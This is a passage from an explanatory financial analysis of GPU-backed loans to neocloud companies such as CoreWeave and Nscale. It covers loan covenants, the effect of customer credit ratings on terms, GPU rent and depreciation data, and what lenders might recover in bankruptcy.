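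Lenders might also have trouble reaching the chips. The servers are in four data centers, under leases and service agreements with other companies. Lenders need the landlords' permission to enter and remove anything, and a separate agreement to take over a lease. CoreWeave had to use its best efforts to get the access agreements within 120 days, but it did not guarantee that it would get them. A landlord who is owed rent might be slow to cooperate.

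Lenders can avoid some of this by taking over the whole company. The immediate owner has pledged 100% of the vehicle's shares to them, so they can take over a business that already holds the servers, the leases and the right to collect rent. This is usually better than selling machines one by one, and it works best when the customer is healthy and the dispute is with CoreWeave. If the customer has left, the lenders take over a company with large bills and no income.

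CoreWeave has also guaranteed the loan, and its filing describes the guarantee as unconditional. This gives the lenders full recourse, which means they can claim on the parent company. In the example of the withheld rent, the guarantee means CoreWeave could not abandon the vehicle and leave the lenders with the vehicle's GPUs.

The guarantee is valuable if one vehicle has a problem of its own, such as a flood or a dispute with a single customer, but worth much less if the whole business is in trouble, because CoreWeave has given similar guarantees to other vehicles and cannot pay them all at once. The lenders also have no lien on CoreWeave's other property, so once they had used up the vehicle's assets, they would be unsecured creditors of CoreWeave, in the same position as holders of its ordinary bonds.

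The arrangement is therefore lopsided. The vehicle's separate status protects its lenders from CoreWeave's other creditors, but nothing protects CoreWeave from the vehicle's debts.

### What counts as a default

A default lets the lenders demand repayment of the whole loan at once. Missing a principal payment is an immediate default, and a missed interest payment becomes one after three business days, unless CoreWeave supplies the money in time. Breaching the coverage ratio requirement can also lead to default.

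Many loans contain a cross-default clause, which puts a borrower in default if it fails to pay someone else. Lenders want this so that they can act at the same time as other creditors, before the remaining cash is gone. The clause in DDTL 5.0 covers other debts of more than $35 million, but only those of the vehicle, its subsidiaries and its immediate holding company, not CoreWeave's own. Since the vehicle's general allowance for other borrowing is only $25 million, the clause may never have much effect.

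The bankruptcy clause has the same limits. This loan would not default under either clause just because CoreWeave failed to pay its bonds or even filed for bankruptcy. Lenders have reason to accept this, because the vehicle can still repay its debt if the two customers keep paying, and a forced default would put a working business at risk. But lenders may have to wait while the company that runs their servers collapses. They could act only once its problems affected the vehicle, for example when CoreWeave stopped performing its services agreement.

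The vehicle also defaults if the customer contracts or a data-center lease are cancelled in full, or if the other party has given notice to terminate and the time to fix the problem has run out. Suspension of a contract or a serious breach by either side counts as a default only after the vehicle has had at least 90 days to fix it. Even before a default, a breach that would allow termination triggers the cash trap, which keeps money that would have gone to CoreWeave in a locked account.

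These clauses protect lenders better against a complete termination than against a partial cancellation or a long billing dispute. A notice that ends only part of a contract does not count as a termination, so a customer could give up a large share of its machines without triggering the termination clause. Lenders would then have to rely on the coverage ratio to detect the loss. A customer that disputes its bills while the contract stays in force may also avoid triggering the clause for months.

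Lenders care so much about who the customer is because none of the triggers can make an insolvent customer pay. The lien on the contract becomes a claim in the customer's bankruptcy, and the lenders would wait alongside its other creditors. The reserve lasts about a month. After that, the lenders have the chips and CoreWeave's guarantee, which may be weak at that point if the same customer also rented from CoreWeave's other vehicles.

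The loan also has a takeover rule, which matters for Musk's prediction that larger firms will absorb many neoclouds. If CoreWeave sold the vehicle, the vehicle would have to repay the whole loan. But the rule covers only the ownership of the vehicle and its holding companies, so a company that bought all of CoreWeave could probably leave the loan in place and take on the guarantee with it. Terms like these would make it easier for a rival to buy a whole neocloud than to buy only its best contract.

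### How the form has changed since 2023

CoreWeave began borrowing against GPUs in 2023. The filings database BamSEC lists a credit agreement from 16 May 2024 in which the borrower was already a separate subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV. It also lists later amendments and a "limited waiver", in which lenders agree not to enforce a particular term.

Such changes are common. CoreWeave closed its DDTL 3.0 loan in July 2025, and its *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) is dated 31 December 2025, five months later. Covenants often lead to negotiation because lenders who could seize thousands of GPUs may prefer to change a date or a ratio, perhaps for a fee, and collect interest rather than run a data center.

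CoreWeave says its DDTL 3.0 loan provided $2.6 billion to serve a contract with OpenAI, at an interest rate of SOFR plus 4 percentage points. DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan, followed in March 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) called it the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. DDTL 5.0 followed in May with a lower rating and a much wider group of investors.

Selling the loan publicly made more money available, but it may also make a rescue harder to arrange. A few banks that know the borrower can agree on a waiver in a meeting, whereas most changes to this loan need approval from the holders of more than half of it, and those holders change as investors trade their pieces.

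In DDTL 5.0 and earlier loans, the customer contracts lasted at least as long as the debt, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). But in August 2026, lenders agreed to DDTL 5.5, a loan of about five years on contracts that average three years. CoreWeave (2026) presented the deal as a sign of confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. For roughly the last two years of the loan, the rent has to come from renewals or new customers.

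## Why does the customer's credit rating set the terms?

CoreWeave took out two GPU-backed loans in 2026 at very different interest rates. DDTL 4.0, in March, cost SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points, while DDTL 5.5, in August, cost SOFR plus 5.50. CoreWeave was to run the machines in both cases, but different customers had promised to pay the rent.

CoreWeave did not name the customers behind its March and August loans. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion support the March loan. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* cites another Bloomberg report that the August loan pays for computing power for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

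The table below compares DDTL 5.0, the loan described in the previous section, with a loan to another neocloud, Nscale. The Nscale loan pays for GPUs at Ward County, the former bitcoin mine in Texas from which Nscale will supply Microsoft. On 31 August, Nscale (2026) announced that it could borrow up to $1.85 billion and that the loan had an investment-grade rating, but gave no interest rate. The spread and advance rate for the Nscale loan come from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the newsletter *Adding It Up*, which cites Nscale's prospectus.

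| | CoreWeave DDTL 4.0 | Nscale Ward County | CoreWeave DDTL 5.0 | CoreWeave DDTL 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2026 | August 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
| Amount | $8.5 billion | Up to $1.85 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customer | One, reportedly Meta | Microsoft | Two, both below investment grade | Several, reportedly including Anthropic |
| Loan's rating | A3 / A (low) | Investment grade, exact level not announced | Ba2 / BB+ | Ba2 / BB+ |
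| Recourse to the parent | Only for "bad acts" | Not announced | Full | Full |
| Advance rate | 90% | Up to 90% | 71.42% | 70% |
| Spread over SOFR | 2.25 points | 2.375 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| Customer contracts | Last as long as the loan | Length not announced | Last as long as the loan | Average three years, on a five-year loan |

Nscale, a younger company, paid only an eighth of a point more than CoreWeave had paid in March. In the same month, CoreWeave paid more than twice Nscale's spread on a loan tied to customers with weaker credit.

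The customers' credit explains only part of the gap between DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.5, because the contracts behind DDTL 5.5 are also shorter. DDTL 5.0 helps separate the two effects because its contracts last as long as the loan. CoreWeave describes both customers behind it as large and below investment grade, and the loan cost 2.25 points more than DDTL 4.0. DDTL 5.5 cost another point, which probably reflects its shorter contracts and more nervous lenders. Four loans are a small sample, but CoreWeave's own credit can't explain such different prices within five months.

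CoreWeave fully guaranteed DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5, but on DDTL 4.0 it is liable only for specified "bad acts", which in such loans usually means fraud and similar misconduct. Even with this weaker guarantee, lenders charged half the spread on DDTL 4.0 that they charged on DDTL 5.0, so they evidently valued one strong customer's promise far more than CoreWeave's.

Musk said that lenders had shut out businesses without substantial revenue from sources other than AI data centers. In DDTL 4.0 and the Ward County loan, the neocloud had no such revenue, but its customer did. But both loans closed before October, so they cannot show whether lenders would still have accepted this arrangement when Musk wrote.

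An investment-grade rating does not guarantee a low interest rate. In March, CoreWeave could borrow at a fixed rate of about 5.9% on a loan that Moody's rated A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade. But SpaceX paid more than 8% on most of its chip financing in November.

### What a higher advance rate is worth

A few points on the advance rate make a large difference to what a neocloud can build.

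| Advance rate | Loan per $100 of equipment | Neocloud's share | Equipment it can buy with $1 billion of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $90 | $10 | $10 billion |
| 75% | $75 | $25 | $4 billion |
| 70% | $70 | $30 | $3.3 billion |

With the same amount of its own money, a neocloud serving Meta can therefore build three times as much as one borrowing on the terms of DDTL 5.5. It also pays less interest on each $100 of spending, even though it borrows more of it. If SOFR is 4%, a $90 loan at SOFR plus 2.25 points costs $5.63 in its first year, and a $70 loan at SOFR plus 5.50 points costs $6.65.

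The gap widens if the neocloud also borrows its own share. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15% in mid-October. At that rate, borrowing the missing $10 would add $1.50 a year, and borrowing the missing $30 would add $4.50. The yearly total for every $100 of equipment would be about $7.10 with the strong customer and $11.15 with the weaker ones.

Cape Fear Advisors compares the neocloud's share with Nvidia's profit, since Nvidia could help its customers by cutting prices or investing in them. Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $75 on $100 of equipment. Covering the neocloud's share would take 13% of that profit if lenders advance 90% of the cost, 33% if they advance 75%, and 40% if they advance 70%. Nvidia could afford this for a few favored customers, but doing it for the whole industry would be expensive.

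Lenders can lend more against a strong customer partly because they accept a smaller safety margin. DDTL 4.0 requires a debt service coverage ratio of 1.15, compared with 1.35 for DDTL 5.5. The hypothetical block from the earlier sections costs $100 million and brings in $26 million a year after running costs. The table shows the largest loan the block could support if SOFR were 4% and the vehicle repaid in equal monthly payments over five years.

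| Interest rate | Required coverage ratio | Largest loan |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5%, as on DDTL 5.5 | 1.35 | $76 million |
| 9.5% | 1.15 | $90 million |
| 6.25%, as on DDTL 4.0 | 1.15 | $97 million |

Lowering the required ratio adds about $14 million to the loan, while the lower interest rate adds only $7 million. If running costs stayed the same, a vehicle with a ratio of 1.15 could lose only about 8% of its rent before it was unable to make its loan payments. Lenders can accept that margin only if they expect the customer to pay in full for the life of the loan.

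The DDTL 4.0 lenders also wait longer before lending. TheEnergyMag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026) explains that under DDTL 4.0 a cluster of GPUs counts toward the loan only after the customer has accepted it in writing and the borrower has certified that testing is complete. Much of DDTL 5.0 required only that the servers had arrived at a site with power. CoreWeave therefore needs other money to pay for Meta's machines until Meta accepts them, when it can borrow 90% of the cost. According to CoreWeave, it could also draw only about $7.5 billion of DDTL 4.0 at first, with the rest available once the assets had "stabilized".

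Nscale's 90% advance rate may make its terms look better than they are, for a different reason. At that rate, a $1.85 billion loan would finance 90% of about $2.1 billion of equipment. On the earlier estimate, the GPUs planned for the site would cost more than $3 billion. Either the loan covers only some of the GPUs, or Nscale is borrowing much less than 90% of their total cost.

### The limits in CoreWeave's bonds

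CoreWeave's unsecured bondholders also distinguish between strong and weak customers. They can count only on what is left after a vehicle repays its own lenders. If the collateral is worth $100, CoreWeave and its creditors are left with $10 when the vehicle owes $90, or $25 when it owes $75. Bondholders therefore want to limit how much the vehicles borrow, especially when the customer may not pay.

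CoreWeave's *9.625% Senior Notes due 2032 Indenture* (2026), the contract with the buyers of bonds it sold in June, sets these limits:

- A vehicle's loan may equal up to 90% of the value of its collateral if a "material portion" of its contracts is with investment-grade customers.
- The limit is 75% if a material portion is with customers below investment grade.
- CoreWeave may guarantee a subsidiary's debt within the same two limits.

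The indenture limits the loan to a percentage of the collateral's value, which CoreWeave itself determines in good faith. Cape Fear Advisors treat the limits as equivalent to advance rates, but an advance rate is a percentage of what the equipment cost. A signed customer contract can make the collateral worth more than that cost. If the equipment cost $100 and CoreWeave valued it and its contract at $120, the 75% limit would allow a loan of $90.

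A "material portion" also need not be a majority, so a vehicle with one contract from Microsoft and several from start-ups could meet both descriptions. For guarantees, such a vehicle would fall under the 90% limit, because the indenture applies the 75% limit only when the 90% limit does not apply. CoreWeave might therefore raise the limit for a group of weaker customers by adding a strong one.

Other clauses let CoreWeave borrow outside these limits. It can take on purchase loans and leases for the full price of equipment, in any amount, as long as the lender's claim covers only that equipment. The 90% and 75% figures therefore indicate how bondholders rank customers but do little to limit borrowing. The secured lenders on DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 were stricter, advancing about 70% of cost. That would be below the 75% limit unless CoreWeave valued the collateral at less than it had paid.

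A separate clause for OpenAI allows loans against its contracts to reach 75% of the collateral's value, or 90% if OpenAI gets an investment-grade rating. The clause also contains a more generous option, which Cape Fear Advisors leave out. If the debt consists only of equipment financing, it may equal 100% of the project's costs, which the indenture defines broadly enough to include construction, operation and the financing itself. Bondholders thus accepted very high borrowing against OpenAI's contracts but capped the total at $7 billion.

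The August guarantee of DDTL 5.5 also discounts revenue from customers with weaker credit. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave must keep at least $1 billion of contracted revenue, and each dollar from a customer rated below investment grade counts as only 75 cents. CoreWeave's total backlog in June was about a hundred times that minimum, so it is unlikely to fall short soon.

### Why AI labs are weaker customers

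Anthropic and OpenAI rent enormous amounts of computing power, but lenders care about whether they could keep paying in a slump. Nearly all their income comes from AI, so if demand for AI fell sharply, a lab might miss its rent just as GPU rents and resale prices were falling. The lender would then have to find a new customer in a weak market. Meta would still have its advertising business in that slump, and its promise to pay is most valuable to a lender when chip prices are low.

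The labs have also committed to spend very large sums for such young companies. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has promised SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda tens of billions of dollars each. Each new contract adds to a neocloud's backlog, but it also adds to the total bills Anthropic must be able to pay before any one neocloud's lenders can count on being repaid.

In mid-October 2026, Anthropic had no rating from Moody's, S&P or Fitch, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A smaller agency, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), had rated it BB+ in June, one step below investment grade, using financial information that Anthropic supplied. OpenAI was also below investment grade. Bankers for both companies were pressing the large agencies to give them investment-grade ratings after they went public. Going public would help because each lab would raise money it never has to repay and would have to publish its accounts.

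Under CoreWeave's indenture, Anthropic might not need a rating from Moody's or S&P to count as an investment-grade customer. An investment-grade rating from either agency is enough, but if neither has rated a customer, another recognized agency's rating counts instead. If KBRA raised Anthropic's rating by one step, CoreWeave could treat Anthropic as investment grade. If Moody's or S&P then gave Anthropic a junk rating and the other had not rated it, KBRA's rating would no longer count.

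Lenders do not have to follow the indenture's definition, and many would probably want a rating from Moody's or S&P. Such a rating would attract more lenders. Insurance companies hold mostly investment-grade debt because regulators make them keep more capital against riskier debt. Insurers joined DDTL 4.0, and Blackstone's credit and insurance business was its lead investor. CoreWeave's financing chief told the Financial Times in October that contracts with lower-rated customers would eventually reach "the insurance tranche" too, and that the labs' share sales would help.

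If an upgrade moved a lab from the terms of DDTL 5.5 to those of DDTL 4.0, a neocloud buying $10 billion of equipment for the lab would need $1 billion of its own money instead of $3 billion. The neocloud probably would not get all of that improvement, because a lab that had just reached BBB- would still be a weaker customer than Meta, and the upgrade would not lengthen the lab's contracts.

Loans that neoclouds have already signed would not automatically become cheaper either. CoreWeave would have to refinance its loans to get a lower rate, and could owe a substantial fee for repaying early. The main benefit would come with the next loan. In the meantime, a lab can rely on a stronger company's credit, as Anthropic does where Google guarantees its rent.

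Depending on the customer can also hurt lenders. DDTL 4.0 matures in March 2032, and its lenders have almost no claim on CoreWeave if Meta's finances deteriorate before then. Meta's free cash flow was already negative, though the company could still comfortably pay its rent.

### When the loan outlasts the contract

DDTL 5.5 runs until 1 September 2031, about two years longer than its average customer contract. Its lenders therefore depend first on the customers' ability to pay and then on their willingness to renew. If those customers leave, others may not pay enough for three-year-old chips.

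Suppose the invented block's vehicle borrows $70 million at 9.5% and repays it over five years in equal monthly payments, which total $17.6 million a year. When a three-year contract ends, the vehicle still owes $32 million, or 46% of the loan.

If running costs are unchanged, the vehicle must then rent out the chips for at least 79% of the original price to make its loan payments, and about 95% to keep its coverage ratio at 1.35. A 10% discount for a new customer would put the vehicle in breach unless CoreWeave added money. Older chips can find customers, as the H100 has shown, but the vehicle needs most of the original rent to pay its debts.

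Lenders could avoid the risk by demanding full repayment within three years, but at the same interest rate and coverage ratio, the block could then support a loan of only $50 million. Repaying the other $20 million depends on customers who have not yet signed.

CoreWeave says lenders accept this risk because they are confident in GPUs. It also says shorter contracts often command higher prices and appeal to large businesses that do not want to commit for five years. A higher rent would protect lenders because the vehicle could repay more before the contract ended. But in the example, the rent would have to be about 26% higher for the vehicle to repay the whole $70 million in three years with the same safety margin.

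The customers also have some advantages over a single AI lab. If one leaves, the others may stay. The trading firms earn their money in financial markets, so they could keep paying through an AI slump, though they might also be the first to decide they needed fewer GPUs.

The terms suggest that lenders saw the loan as riskier. TheEnergyMag reports that the arrangers first offered it at 4.25 to 4.5 points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar, then raised the spread to as much as 5.5 points and cut the price to 97 cents. If CoreWeave sold the loan at that price, it received $78 million less than it must repay on the full $2.6 billion. The extra point of interest over DDTL 5.0 costs up to another $26 million a year.

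CoreWeave described DDTL 5.5 as "meaningfully oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than it sought. This is consistent with the higher price, because a loan attracts more investors when it pays more. In May, by contrast, strong demand for DDTL 5.0 had let CoreWeave cut the spread by half a point during the sale. By August, lenders were willing to finance shorter contracts, but only on much better terms than the arrangers first offered.

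Lenders took most of their compensation in interest and very little in extra security. The advance rate fell from 71.42% to 70%, so CoreWeave put in only $1.42 more for every $100 of equipment. CoreWeave's guarantee offers some further protection, but it would be weakest when GPUs are plentiful and rents are low, which is also when customers are most likely to leave.

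## What would lenders recover if a neocloud failed?

If a vehicle's customers stop paying and its parent company cannot make up the difference, lenders have to recover their money by selling the chips or renting them to someone else. Nobody knows how much either would bring in, because no large neocloud appears to have gone bankrupt by early December 2026, though small firms may have closed without a court case or publicity. The best clues come from GPU rents, bankruptcy law and the experience of lenders to bitcoin miners in 2022.

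### GPU rents and resale prices

*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) argues that GPUs lose value faster than neoclouds repay the loans against them, citing a 57% fall in H100 rental prices over about two years. That figure comes from an index that fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.84 in October 2025. But the index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which usually charge more than neoclouds. One-year contract prices are closer to what a neocloud earns, and they started much lower and fell less, from about $3.00 to about $1.70, or 43%.

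Then customers began to run short of chips. By February 2026, H100s for immediate rental had sold out, and by April one-year contracts cost about 40% more than in October.

Rents for newer chips kept rising through the autumn. A December TechCrunch report, reprinted in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives two rent estimates for the B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. One is from SemiAnalysis and the other from Ornn, which sells GPU price data. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers the B300, a more powerful Blackwell chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid neoclouds $2.74 an hour for the H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

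| Chip | Measure | Earlier price per hour | Latest price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | SemiAnalysis index | $2.84 (October 2025) | $2.80 (March 2026) |
| H100 | SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.45 to $1.95 (October 2025) | $2.10 to $2.70 (April 2026) |
| H100 | Neocloud transactions, from EconoTimes | Not given | $2.74 (mid-October 2026) |
| B200 | SemiAnalysis index | $5.52 (three months earlier) | $6.62 (early December 2026) |
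| B200 | Ornn | $6.38 (three months earlier) | $8.92 (early December 2026) |
| B300 | Implied price, from EconoTimes | About $11.50 (a week earlier) | $10.85 (28 November 2026) |

Both B200 estimates rose, but they differ by more than $2, so a lender could value the same cluster very differently depending on which one it used.

Prices rose less for longer contracts. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that, between May and November, the B200's price rose 28% for immediate rental, 22% for a 12-month contract and 14% for a 24-month contract. Customers paid heavily for chips they could use at once but were less willing to commit to high prices for two years.

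While the original customer is still paying, lenders also receive much less than these prices suggest. Cape Fear Advisors found that contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half as much per megawatt as three-to-six-month deals. IREN's contract with Microsoft pays about $9.7 million a year per megawatt, while CoreWeave's short deals pay about $40 million. If a customer with a cheap five-year contract stopped paying in a strong market, its replacement might pay more.

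By late November the market showed signs of weakening. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had returned chips and that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The lower price was still above both B200 estimates, so SpaceX may only have been bringing its rents closer to those of its competitors.

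Some of the extra supply came from a new US ban on giving Chinese customers remote access to advanced chips. The head of one neocloud told TechCrunch that perhaps a gigawatt of computing capacity would return to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. An Ornn executive saw one small drop in immediate rentals when the ban took effect and none afterwards. Both executives' companies depend on the GPU market, but the indexes so far support their accounts.

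The rise in chip rents may not last. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that the price of using AI models fell sharply in 2026 while rents rose. If a company earns less for each answer its model gives, it will eventually struggle to pay more for chips.

Resale prices are much harder to find than rents. A new H100 card cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, excluding the server, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). A used card should sell for less, but probably not a trivial amount while rents are high, because a card rented all year at $2.74 an hour brings in $24,000 before power and other costs. People trade loose cards, but *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that none of the neoclouds it examined uses those prices to value its equipment in its filings.

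### The dispute over useful life

Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years they expect it to be useful. CoreWeave uses six years, and Nebius moved from four to five in January 2026. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two to three years was more realistic for AI chips.

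The choice changes a company's reported profit but not its cash. The invented block from the earlier sections costs $100 million and brings in $26 million a year after running costs. Before interest, it makes a profit of $9.3 million a year if the company assumes the servers last six years, and $6 million if it assumes five. If it assumes three, the block loses $7.3 million a year. In each case, the company has the same $26 million from the block to pay its lenders that year.

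How long the chips actually last matters much more, because it determines how many years they can be rented out. CFi.CN's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026) summarizes a research note's calculation that a typical neocloud project earns less than its financing costs if its GPUs last under five years. The note put depreciation at about half of neoclouds' revenue and interest at a fifth. If a company that assumes its GPUs last six years changed that to four, depreciation would rise from half of revenue to three-quarters, leaving 5% for everything else after interest.

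Many older chips were still in demand in 2026. In *Charts of the Week*, Sternstein (2026) showed that every model in Ornn's data rented for more in late October than in January, including the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020. Rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if they had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years. Sternstein writes for a16z, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, but he acknowledges that A100 and H100 rents had spent more time below that line than above it.

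A GPU may lose resale value even while its rent stays high, because it has fewer years left to earn that rent. If it earns a steady rent for six years and then becomes worthless, it loses about a sixth of its original value each year. Sternstein's data make a six-year life more believable, but a lender cannot assume that a chip is worth 143% more than the accounts show.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) gives a reason older chips could stay in use. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented hardware. At a given level of ability, the cheapest open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the price of a closed one. If customers move to these models, they can choose whichever chips run them most cheaply, and those may not be the newest.

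Rents do eventually fall. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, divides 17 chip models into three groups by age and tracks their advertised prices. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, but the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. (The providers in the sample change from month to month, so some of the movement may come from that.)

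Electricity shortages could shorten a chip's working life even while customers still want it. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so an operator with a full data center and no prospect of a bigger grid connection may remove profitable old servers because new ones would earn more in their place. That would benefit the operator but leave the lender with collateral that needs another data center.

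### A five-year loan compared with the chips' value

In the invented example, the vehicle borrows $70 million at 9% and repays it in 60 equal monthly payments. The table below compares the loan with two estimates of the servers' value. With slow depreciation, the servers lose a sixth of their original cost each year, as in CoreWeave's accounts. With fast depreciation, they lose 35% of their remaining value each year, about as fast as H100 rents fell in SemiAnalysis's index up to October 2025.

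| End of year | Loan balance | Value with slow depreciation | Value with fast depreciation | Shortfall with fast depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $70.0 million | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | None |
| 1 | $58.4 million | $83.3 million | $65.0 million | None |
| 2 | $45.7 million | $66.7 million | $42.3 million | $3.4 million |
| 3 | $31.8 million | $50.0 million | $27.5 million | $4.3 million |
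| 4 | $16.6 million | $33.3 million | $17.9 million | None |
| 5 | Nothing | $16.7 million | $11.6 million | None |

If the servers lose value slowly, lenders could sell them at the end of any year for almost 30% less than they are worth and still get all their money back. If the servers lose value quickly, a sale in the middle of the loan would leave lenders slightly short of full repayment.

Feeley's own example looks far worse. He imagines a $1 billion cluster with $700 million of debt, and calculates that the servers would be worth about $430 million after two years, leaving a gap of $270 million, or 27% of the original cost. But he doesn't subtract any repayments from the debt, and in loans like CoreWeave's the borrower repays principal every month. In the table, the vehicle has repaid $24.3 million by the end of the second year, which closes most of the gap.

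Feeley's figures fit a loan that the borrower plans to refinance at the end, such as a bridge loan or one with a large final payment. They also show what happens when repayments stop early. If the customer left in the first month, lenders would still be owed the full $70 million while the servers lost value every week.

Lenders are more exposed when a loan covers more of the equipment's cost. The March loan reportedly backed by Meta covered 90%. With a five-year loan of $90 million at that level and 6.25% interest, the chips would be worth about $15 million less than the remaining debt after two years of fast depreciation. The March loan's lenders rely on Meta to pay, and the chips would repay only part of the debt if Meta did not.

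Delay is also expensive. If the vehicle defaulted at the end of the second year and lenders needed six months to sell the servers, the fast rate would reduce their value from $42.3 million to $34.1 million. The shortfall would grow from $3.4 million to $11.6 million, without any interest for the six months. (US bankruptcy law generally does not allow interest during the case to a secured lender whose collateral is worth less than its loan.)

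Even the fast estimate may be too high if rents fall sharply, because running costs do not fall with them. If the block's rent dropped by 43%, as one-year H100 contracts did, it would bring in $22.8 million a year and still cost $14 million to run. The cash left for lenders would fall by two-thirds, from $26 million a year to $8.8 million. Over the remaining four years of a six-year life, that comes to $35 million, less than the $45.7 million debt. A buyer would pay less than $35 million, since the money would arrive slowly and might not arrive at all.

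### Who is paid first

In a US bankruptcy, each secured lender has first claim on the proceeds of its own collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy generally come next, including legal fees and payments to suppliers who keep the business running, followed by certain wages and taxes. Unsecured creditors share what remains, and shareholders receive something only if every creditor has been repaid. If the business needs cash to survive, a court can let a new lender be repaid before the old ones, but it must protect the existing secured lenders from losing money as a result.

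Even without a lien, the vehicle's creditors would have a claim on its assets ahead of the parent's bondholders, because the parent owns only shares in the vehicle. Lawyers call this structural subordination.

Suppose a neocloud and its only vehicle both fail. The vehicle owes its lenders $46 million. The parent has $20 million in cash and owes $50 million on unsecured bonds. The table ignores legal costs.

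| Servers sell for | Parent guaranteed the loan? | Vehicle's lenders receive | Parent's bondholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Either way | $46 million (100%) | $34 million (68%) |
| $34 million | No | $34 million (74%) | $20 million (40%) |
| $34 million | Yes | $43.6 million (95%) | $10.4 million (21%) |

In the third case, the vehicle's lenders also have a claim on the parent, and they take almost half of its cash. US courts generally let a creditor with a guarantee claim the whole debt from the guarantor, not just the $12 million still unpaid, as long as it never collects more than it lent. Guarantees like those CoreWeave gave on its later loans therefore protect the vehicle's lenders largely at the bondholders' expense.

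The bondholders gain from a sale only if the servers sell for more than the loan. The vehicle's lenders have little reason to wait for a higher price once a sale would repay them in full, but bondholders would usually prefer to keep the business running in the hope that rents recover.

Real neoclouds have many vehicles, and one with a strong customer could keep paying its lenders while another failed. Any profit from the healthy vehicle would go to the parent company, whose bondholders would compete for it with the failed vehicle's lenders.

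### What happens to the customer contract

A bankrupt neocloud can keep its customer contracts. In Chapter 11, the US reorganization process, a company may choose which unfinished contracts to continue and which to abandon. To continue one, it must make good on any missed obligations and show that it can meet future ones. It can usually also transfer the contract to a buyer who can do the work, even if the contract forbids transfers.

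Many contracts let a customer leave if its supplier files for bankruptcy, but US courts generally will not enforce such a clause during the case. A neocloud's customer can still object if the machines stop working, and it does not have to pay for computing power it never receives. Lenders who want customers to keep paying must therefore make sure that someone continues to fund electricity, repairs and staff.

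This matters most to customers who would struggle to leave. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026), said a customer that only trains models can move to another cloud with some delay. One that uses the GPUs to serve its own customers must also move live data and software. Greg Clark of the technology firm GDT warned that replacement capacity was very hard to find in any case. That shortage helps lenders, because a customer that can't easily move is more likely to cooperate with a rescue.

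The neocloud might itself want to abandon a contract. If short-term rents are several times the price set in a five-year contract, bankruptcy would let the vehicle drop the contract and offer the chips to someone else. The old customer would have a claim for damages, but the claim would be unsecured and rank behind the vehicle's lenders. Lenders might still prefer Microsoft at a low rent to a start-up at a high one.

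A customer that has paid in advance has more to lose because, unless it negotiated a lien, it becomes an unsecured creditor for any service it paid for but did not receive. If the contract continues, the customer will expect to deduct its prepayment from later bills, so the vehicle's lenders will receive less cash than the headline rent.

The same rules can hurt lenders if the customer goes bankrupt. An AI lab in Chapter 11 could abandon its take-or-pay contract, leaving the vehicle with an unsecured claim against the lab instead of years of rent.

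### Seizing the chips or replacing the operator

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, its creditors must stop trying to collect debts or seize property unless the court gives them permission. If the vehicle files, its lenders need that permission to remove the servers. If only the parent files, the vehicle's own property usually remains outside the case and lenders can act against it, which is one reason they insist on a separate company.

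Lenders would still have to pay to disconnect the machines, move them out of someone else's building and test them. Nvidia's largest rack systems weigh more than a tonne and use liquid cooling, so they need a specially prepared hall. The servers would earn nothing until a buyer found another site with power.

Cape Fear Advisors argues that operators rarely move installed racks, because a hall with power, cooling and network connections is scarcer than the chips. When a contract ends, the operator finds a new customer for the same machines. The loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale prohibit them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, which suggests that the lenders see the rent as their main protection.

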